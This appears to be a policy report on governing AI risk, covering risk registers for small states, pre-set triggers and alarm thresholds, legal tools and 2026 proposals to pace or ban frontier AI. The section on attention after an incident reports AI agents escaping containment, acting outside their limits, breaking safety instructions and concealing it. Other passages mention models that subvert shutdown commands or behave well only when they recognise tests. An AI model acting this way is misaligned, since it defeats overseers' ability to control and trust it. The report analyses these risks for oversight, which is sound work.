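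Many countries hardly appear in the evidence. The readiness index covers three African countries, Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa, and only three low-income or lower-middle-income countries worldwide. The UN panel is more representative, with members from every region and no more than two of any nationality, but its makeup doesn't provide data on harms that nobody has measured.

These countries cannot wait. Iluobe and Selvan mention altered audio clips that helped to inflame ethnic tension during Kenya's 2022 election, and OpenAI's finding that someone had tried to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election. They argue that the most important risks for African countries are already present or building up, for example as governments come to depend on foreign suppliers. They therefore reject the argument that AI safety is a luxury to be addressed only once people have clinics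 and electricity.

That answer is persuasive for election interference and dependence on suppliers, but weaker for a takeover by a highly capable AI system, which Ghana's government can do little to prevent by itself. Iluobe and Selvan argue that such risks require international coordination, since no national parliament can govern them alone. Neighbouring countries could jointly fund one technical office and send one representative to international meetings with all their findings. Nigeria could contribute to such an office, because its AI strategy already includes a formal framework for assessing risk.

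### Attention after an incident

Political attention tends to follow the latest event. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, members of Congress demanded urgent action, according to Hiscott and colleagues. In September, the UN panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident and published it as world leaders arrived in New York. In December, attention turned to cryptography. Responding to incidents is reasonable, because they are evidence and people are briefly willing to act on them. But analysts may drop slow harms, such as lost entry-level jobs, every time something dramatic happens.

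The brief shows one way to respond to an event without exaggerating it. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel separated what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable agents. Bengio explained that researchers had long expected loss of control to require three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three had now come together in a real system.

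The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered two readings. The simpler is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious is that current training methods can give agents their own goals, and that such agents may deliberately break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Both could be true, but they call for different remedies, since better isolation fixes only the first problem. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

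A government could do something similar by recording which scores an event changes. For loss of control, the Hugging Face break-in barely changed the present burden, because it hit one platform and caused no known injuries. It did not change the worst case, but it greatly strengthened the evidence that agents can act together outside their limits. It also made preparedness look worse, because containment had failed at a leading developer. A minister could see from this record why the incident mattered without concluding that loss of control was now the country's largest AI risk.

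Analysts also need protected time for scheduled reviews. An office could reserve 70% of their hours for this work and use the rest for whatever is in the news. In an emergency, the minister could override this rule, but would have to name the reviews that the office will postpone.

### A minimum version for a small state

A country of a million people can't build an AISI, but it can produce a useful assessment without one. Two officials could maintain a register of about 12 risks with the four scores for each. Reviewing each risk for half a day every quarter would take 24 working days a year. The officials could spend most of their remaining time collecting local evidence, which nobody else will collect for them.

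| Score | What to borrow | What to find out at home |
|---|---|---|
| Present burden | Definitions and examples from public incident collections | Fraud reports, calls to victims' helplines, and school and hospital records |
| Plausible worst case | Findings of the two international scientific assessments | Which local services share one AI supplier |
| Strength of evidence | Published results from larger countries' testing institutes | Whether local records support or contradict them |
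| Preparedness | Questions from the readiness index | Repair times, tested backups and who answers the telephone at night |

The officials should telephone the country's five largest banks, its hospitals and its power company once a year and ask which AI systems they use, who supplies them and how long they could operate without them. In a small state this might take two weeks, and it would reveal shared suppliers that no international report could include. The officials should do this instead of testing frontier models themselves, keeping a national incident database or producing an overall ranking.

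They also need two agreements with other countries. One would give them a named contact at a larger testing institute who can explain a new result within a few days. The other would give at least one cleared official access to restricted warnings, even if these contain only a grade and a recommended precaution. Without that access, a small state would learn of results like the cryptography findings from news reports.

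Every quarter, the minister should get a single page that lists only the scores that changed, the evidence behind each change and any score on which the two officials disagree. If their estimates of the chance of a disaster differ by a factor of ten, the page should give both figures, because an average would hide the uncertainty that the minister most needs to know about.

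## Tying warnings to action in advance

A government with an excellent risk assessment can still respond as late as it did without one. Kolt and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act requires companies to keep records and report incidents, but officials must still decide what the information means and whether to act on it. That decision is hardest just after a warning, when the company wants to sell its product and the minister responsible is also dealing with other problems.

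A trigger is a level of an indicator, fixed in advance, at which a stated action must follow. Setting it early moves part of the decision to a calmer time. Companies may also accept a level more easily before anyone knows whose product will reach it first.

### The seven parts of a trigger

In Liu's example, warehouse operators that use robots report how many hours their robots run and how many hours their workers spend on each kind of task. A review starts if robot hours rise by more than 20% within a year while worker hours in the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. It also starts if one platform controls more than half of the automated work capacity in a regional market. Liu says these numbers are illustrative, and no study has validated them.

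The table turns the example into a complete trigger. The indicator and level are Liu's, and the verifier and action follow his suggestions. The deadlines, appeal and expiry date are invented.

| Part | What it settles | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What officials measure | Robot hours, and worker hours in the affected tasks |
| Level | Which reading requires action | Robot hours up more than 20% in a year and worker hours down more than 10% |
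| Verifier | Who confirms the reading | The labour inspectorate, using the robots' own logs |
| Action | What must happen | A review, notice to workers, and retraining that the operator helps to pay for |
| Deadline | When it must happen | Notice and review within 30 days, training places within 120 |
| Appeal | How the operator can object | It has 30 days to show that the reading is wrong, but workers get their notice anyway |
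| Expiry | When the trigger lapses | After three years, unless the ministry renews it using new data |

Suppose an operator's robots ran for 50,000 hours last year and 62,000 this year, a rise of 24%, while the time its workers spent moving goods fell 12%, from 200,000 hours to 176,000. Both conditions are met, so the inspectorate must open a review. If worker hours had fallen only 8%, to 184,000, it would not have to.

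Even this simple trigger can miss gradual change. If robot hours rose by 18% and worker hours fell by 9% every year, no review would ever start, yet after two years robot hours would be up 39% and worker hours down 17%. A second threshold for the change over three years would fix that. The trigger can also start a review when robots have taken over none of the work. A warehouse that handles 12% fewer parcels may cut worker hours by 12% for that reason alone, so hours per parcel would be a better indicator.

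Operators may also manipulate the figures, for instance by recording time spent moving goods under another task. Liu expects this and recommends outside verification, regular changes to the levels, and logs that inspectors can audit. He also wants the burden to depend on the size of the deployment, since a small firm that goes from two robots to three increases its fleet by 50%.

Most countries don't collect such data yet. Until they do, Liu would use rougher signs, such as spending on robots, notices of job cuts, and regional trends in wages and hours. He argues that setting an imperfect threshold that officials can revise is better than waiting until the disruption is obvious. Whether he is right depends on how often the rough signs would lead to false alarms and how much harm each one would do.

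### Setting the level

Suppose, with invented figures, that officials test 1,000 AI products for a danger present in 2% of them. The test sounds an alarm for 90% of the dangerous products, but also for 10% of the safe ones. It catches 18 of the 20 dangerous products and raises 98 false alarms among the other 980. Only 18 of the 116 alarms are real, so a product that sets off an alarm has about a 16% chance of being dangerous.

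An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. If officials act on every alarm, they take 116 actions to stop 18 dangers, which is worthwhile if the average loss from a danger is more than 116/18, or about 6.4, times the cost of an action. Without the test, they would have to act on all 1,000 products to stop all 20 dangers, and the loss would have to be more than 50 times the cost.

Officials can also choose the level that triggers action. A lower level catches more dangers but raises more false alarms. The table compares three levels for the same 1,000 products.

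| Level | Dangers caught | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Best choice if the loss prevented is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 294 | 6% | More than 197 times the cost of acting |
| Middle | 18 | 98 | 16% | 16 to 197 times the cost |
| High | 12 | 10 | 55% | 1.8 to 16 times the cost |

Lowering the alarm from the high level to the middle one stops six more dangers but requires 94 more actions, so it is worthwhile only if the loss from a danger is more than about 16 times the cost of an action. If the loss is ten times the cost, acting on a middle-level alarm is better than ignoring it, but setting the alarm at the high level is better still.

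Cheap, reversible actions should therefore have low triggers, and costly ones high triggers. If an undetected danger would cause a loss of 400, a temporary filter that costs 1 should have the low trigger, a limit on new customers that costs 10 the middle one, and taking the product off the market at a cost of 100 the high one. This assumes that each action would prevent the whole loss. Cheap actions often prevent only part of it, so their triggers should be somewhat higher. An irreversible action, such as destroying a model, costs more than its price because it can't be undone after a false alarm.

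For example, a government could order hospitals to test their backups as soon as a downloadable model takes over AISI's hardest simulated network. A needless test does little harm and might still find a fault. Officials would want much stronger evidence before forcing a company to stop selling a model. AI companies apply the same logic when they set alert levels below their danger thresholds, since reaching an alert level starts preparations rather than a shutdown.

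An easy response to a first alarm is to run a second test. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, the chance of danger after two alarms is 62%. But AI tests can share mistakes, because a model that recognises one laboratory test and behaves well may recognise the next one too. The second check should therefore be of a different kind, such as a search of incident reports.

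The calculation depends heavily on the assumed figure of 2%, and nobody knows the true figure for most AI dangers. If it were 10%, half of the middle-level alarms would be real. If it were 0.2%, fewer than 2% would be, and the loss would have to be about 56 times the cost of acting to justify a response. Officials should write down the figure they assumed, so that others can tell whether a disagreement is about the test or about how common the danger is.

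### Three aims from complexity theory

Kolt and colleagues approach the same problem through complexity theory, the study of systems with many interacting parts, such as financial markets and insect colonies. In these systems a small change can have very large effects, and nobody can reliably predict which small changes will. They derive three aims for AI governance.

Regulators may need to act early and at scale. If a widely used automated trading tool has a flaw, they may need to step in before most of the harm has happened and reach every firm that uses the tool. People can't inspect hundreds of firms in an afternoon, so Kolt and colleagues think automated oversight may be necessary despite its own risks. A trigger should therefore set off an action that works for 500 firms as well as for five. A standing order that every firm must follow when the regulator announces an alarm would do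 this, but a programme of inspections would not.

Rules should also respond to changing conditions. Kolt and colleagues take this idea from environmental management, where authorities adjust a rule as evidence comes in but keep its goal fixed. For example, a fishing quota can change every year while the goal of preserving the stock stays the same. An AI trigger could work similarly if officials had to reconsider its level after every missed danger and after a set number of false alarms.

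The remaining aim is to decide how much evidence a regulator should demand before acting. Kolt and colleagues would accept less evidence where harm spreads from one system to another, because delay can multiply the harm, while the burdens of early safeguards usually just add up. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard after interim results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, instead of waiting for the final report.

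Suppose a safeguard costs 5 a month, and the total damage without it starts at 1 and doubles every month. After three months the safeguard has cost 15 and would have prevented damage of only 8, so it looks like a waste. After six months it has cost 30 and would have prevented 64. A regulator who waited for the damage to exceed the cost would have let much of that damage happen.

This partly answers the usual criticism of the precautionary principle, that it gives up the benefits of new technology without weighing them against the harm. Where harm compounds, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can favour early action. But the argument doesn't apply to every AI risk. A biased hiring program at one employer, for example, may do serious damage without spreading. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely an AI system is connected to others, and leave the thresholds to later research.

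No rule can anticipate everything, so a fixed trigger also needs some flexibility. A government can provide it by having the trigger require a decision by a certain date while letting the regulator decide what to do. The regulator could still choose to do nothing, but would have to publish that choice and its reasons.

### Legal tools that avoid a new statute

If every warning required a new law, each response would have to wait for that law to pass. Legislators can avoid this delay with several tools, each of which can fail in a different way.

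| Tool | Example | Who decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated power | The AI Act's training-compute threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the governments object | Companies lobby over the number, or the Commission leaves it alone |
| Expiry or review clause | American surveillance powers from 2001 | The legislature | It renews a bad rule by habit, or a few members block a good one |
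| Sandbox | National AI sandboxes in the EU | A national authority | Companies with the most to hide don't apply |
| Emergency power | American export controls on AI models | The executive | Officials favour some companies, or never use the power |
| Circuit breaker | Trading halts on American stock exchanges | The rule-makers, in advance | People rush to act before the halt |

The compute threshold shows that a delegated power can go unused even when most experts think the number is out of date. The AI Act gives the Commission this power for five years from August 2024, but the period renews automatically unless Parliament or the governments object. Automatic renewal prevents political deadlock from ending the power, but it also allows the power to continue without anyone checking whether it works.

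An expiry date without automatic renewal forces a vote, though not necessarily a careful one. The US Congress expanded surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and set 16 of the provisions to expire. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Expiry can also favour companies that dislike a rule, since they only have to prevent its renewal. A review clause is safer for rules that protect people, because the rule stays in force during the review.

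In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision, usually with some protection from penalties. The AI Act requires every EU country to have one, alone or jointly with other countries. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to other people. The regulator learns how a product works before it is widely used, which is difficult according to the Collingridge dilemma. But regulators who work beside a company for months may come to share its view of the risks. The public can read the regulator's final report only if the company agrees.

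Emergency powers are the fastest of the tools. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with American export controls. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after they found it had similar capabilities. The US government can therefore hold back a frontier model without a new AI statute. However, a company can't prepare for a capability threshold that officials haven't published, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat its rivals the same way. An emergency power would work better as a trigger if the government published the test in advance and the order lapsed after, say, 60 days unless a court approved it.

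Stock market circuit breakers halt trading automatically at thresholds set in advance. American exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day, again if the fall reaches 13%, and until the next day if it reaches 20%. They halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. China tried a similar scheme in January 2016, with halts at 5% and 7%. Investors seem to have sold faster because they feared being unable to sell later, and the authorities abandoned the scheme within a week. An AI developer that expected to fail next month's test might similarly rush its release, so the test should come before any release rather than on a fixed date.

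*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) proposes circuit breakers inside AI companies. Each would be a yes-or-no check that stops a release when a model breaches a critical safety limit, however well it scores on everything else. This would prevent managers from trading a dangerous result against a profitable one, but they could still press for a lenient limit. A deeper problem is that no measure of AI danger is nearly as clear or as widely trusted as the share index that triggers a stock market's circuit breakers.

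### Proposals to slow, pause or ban AI

In 2026 many people in the AI industry asked for a way to slow AI development. Their proposals are easier to compare if we ask who could tell that it was time to act.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, sets no such moment. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories want mechanisms ready for later use and aren't asking anyone to slow down now. That helped the letter attract people who disagree about timing, but it also means a government could accept the request and fund some research without ever slowing AI development.

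The letter's strongest argument is that companies can't solve the problem separately, because each fears losing ground to the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same dilemma, which the two developers who both skip testing faced in the earlier example. A common trigger could get them out of it. Countries face a similar problem. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China calls the idea a "Cold War tactic".

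#### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made a more specific proposal, outlining a law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

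The most original part is a waiting period meant to keep AI from building its own successors without human understanding. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait considerably. If METR's trend continued, the time horizon of leading models would grow by roughly 45% during a 60-day wait and 75% during a 90-day one.

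Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. If the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges. Lifland considers the wait helpful but too short, and would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate a slowdown with China.

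Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait on its own models. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, ridicules this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). In September he had compared Amodei's plan to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. He now thinks slowing to 85 would be more accurate. Over six more generations of models, a number he uses for illustration, the waits would total 84 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during each wait. Lifland estimates that the waits would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks.

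An evaluator inside the company can check most of this trigger's conditions. Training ends on a recorded date, and computer logs can show which model researchers used. "Significantly greater capabilities" is harder to check, because a company could release ten small improvements and say that none was significant. METR's time horizons for individual models are too imprecise to settle that dispute. A rule that covered every new model, with an exemption for minor fixes, would be easier to enforce.

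The power to block dangerous models has a much less observable trigger, because "unacceptable risk" is a judgement. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a similar approach, in which a company must convince auditors that its model is safe before it proceeds. Westover argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would rely on confused and disputed judgements while companies pressed them to approve the model. Blocking a model at the last moment is also risky, like braking only at the edge of a cliff. Westover adds that regulators could favour some companies, or pause for too long and let an adversary get ahead.

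Lifland shares some of these doubts but still wants governments to have the power, because otherwise companies would judge the risks of their own products. That seems right for an emergency, but for routine use a government needs a trigger that two inspectors would interpret the same way.

#### Limits on computing power and on the age of models

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests two limits that inspectors could measure. The first would require a company to spend at least 70% of its computing power on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for secret work on better models. Auditors wouldn't need to decide what counts as safety research, because a company would gain little from disguising a secret advance as safety work if rivals could then read it. The second would let a company use a model for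 AI research only if the model's training had ended at least nine months earlier.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) agrees that limits on computing power are easy to measure and attractive to negotiators, but says they seem fairly easy to game. For example, a company might buy answers from its own model through an outside customer and use them for research. Computing power is also an indirect indicator, since a better algorithm could speed up progress within the same limit. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose that the government also measure capabilities and adjust the shares. Leicht expects politicians to turn to crude measures, such as shutting down a laboratory, if nobody has prepared better ones before the next scare.

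#### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most drastic proposal, a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines this as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would dissolve companies that break the ban and imprison people for up to 20 years.

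The definition is a poor trigger. Today's leading models match skilled people at many tasks in software and mathematics but still fail at plenty of ordinary office work, so a prosecutor could argue that they already qualify while a company argues that nothing will for years. Testers also can't safely observe whether a system could overthrow humanity. The bill would be easier to apply if it relied on the narrower dangers listed in the summary for a new federal agency to look for, such as models that subvert shutdown commands or carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. Tests can detect both, at least when a model doesn't hide them.

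The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the agency is running and has clear rules for reviewing models. It would be clear when the pause begins if the law says which systems count as advanced, but the government would control when it ends. A president who opposed AI could prolong the pause by appointing nobody to the agency, and one who favoured AI could approve weak rules within weeks to end it early.

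Supporters could answer that a precise trigger matters little if the danger is nearly certain. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who backs the bill, told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the current path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). If the chance of danger is above 50%, acting without an alarm is worthwhile whenever the loss is more than twice the cost of acting. The disagreement is then mainly about how likely the catastrophe is, and better wording won't resolve it.

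| Proposal | What would start the action | Could an inspector observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Nothing stated | No |
| Waiting period | A significantly more capable model finishes training | The date, yes. Whether the model is significantly better, only with a fixed test |
| Power to block models | Unacceptable risk | Only as a judgement |
| Limits on computing power | A company exceeds its permitted share | Yes, with access to its records, though it may disguise some use |
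| Limit on the age of models | A company uses a model that is too new for AI research | Yes, with access to its logs |
| Ban on superintelligence | A system matches people across a broad range of tasks | Not as the sponsors' summary defines it |
| Pause until an agency is ready | The law takes effect | Yes, if it defines advanced AI |

Inspectors could most consistently apply the proposals that measure what a company does with its computers rather than how dangerous its models are. These proposals would sometimes slow harmless work and miss dangers that arise within the limits. A government might accept those errors when ordering a temporary slowdown, which is fairly reversible, but it would need direct evidence of danger before dissolving a company.

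### The charge of regulatory capture

Many critics doubt the motives behind these proposals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which a rule or its regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. Some supporters of regulation are suspicious too. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), Timothy Noah calls Trump foolish for thinking that AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

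David Karpf raises a related objection to Amodei's September plan in *...Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Amodei compared evaluators inside AI companies to bank examiners, and Karpf replies that bank examiners matter only because the government can punish a bank. The November plan would partly address this objection by creating legal duties and giving the government power to block models. The objection still applies to Anthropic's voluntary arrangements and to the White House Accord.

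Nobody can observe a motive, so it is easier to judge the charge of regulatory capture by each rule's effects. Mandatory audits could favour large companies that can afford them. A waiting period mostly restrains the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, so it would be a poor way to shut out newcomers. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as also wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with federal rules. A company that only wanted protection would normally ask for the opposite. The charge of capture is therefore stronger against expensive audits than against the waiting period, though this doesn't prove that the plan is good.

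Westover fears another form of capture, in which auditors pass whatever companies do and dangerous work continues with official approval. If large companies are using a rule to keep out competitors, the number of new developers should fall after it takes effect, especially among small firms. A sign that auditors have become too friendly with the companies they audit would be that they almost never fail one.

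Officials can use the false-alarm calculation to look for friendly auditors. With the middle trigger, 116 of every 1,000 tests should sound an alarm, though only 20 of the products are dangerous. An auditor who ran 50 such tests honestly would have about a 0.2% chance of reporting no alarms, or about 0.5% if none of the products were dangerous. A record of 50 passes would therefore suggest that the test raises fewer false alarms than officials thought, or that the auditor is ignoring the results. Officials could find out which by giving the auditor a few models they already know should fail.
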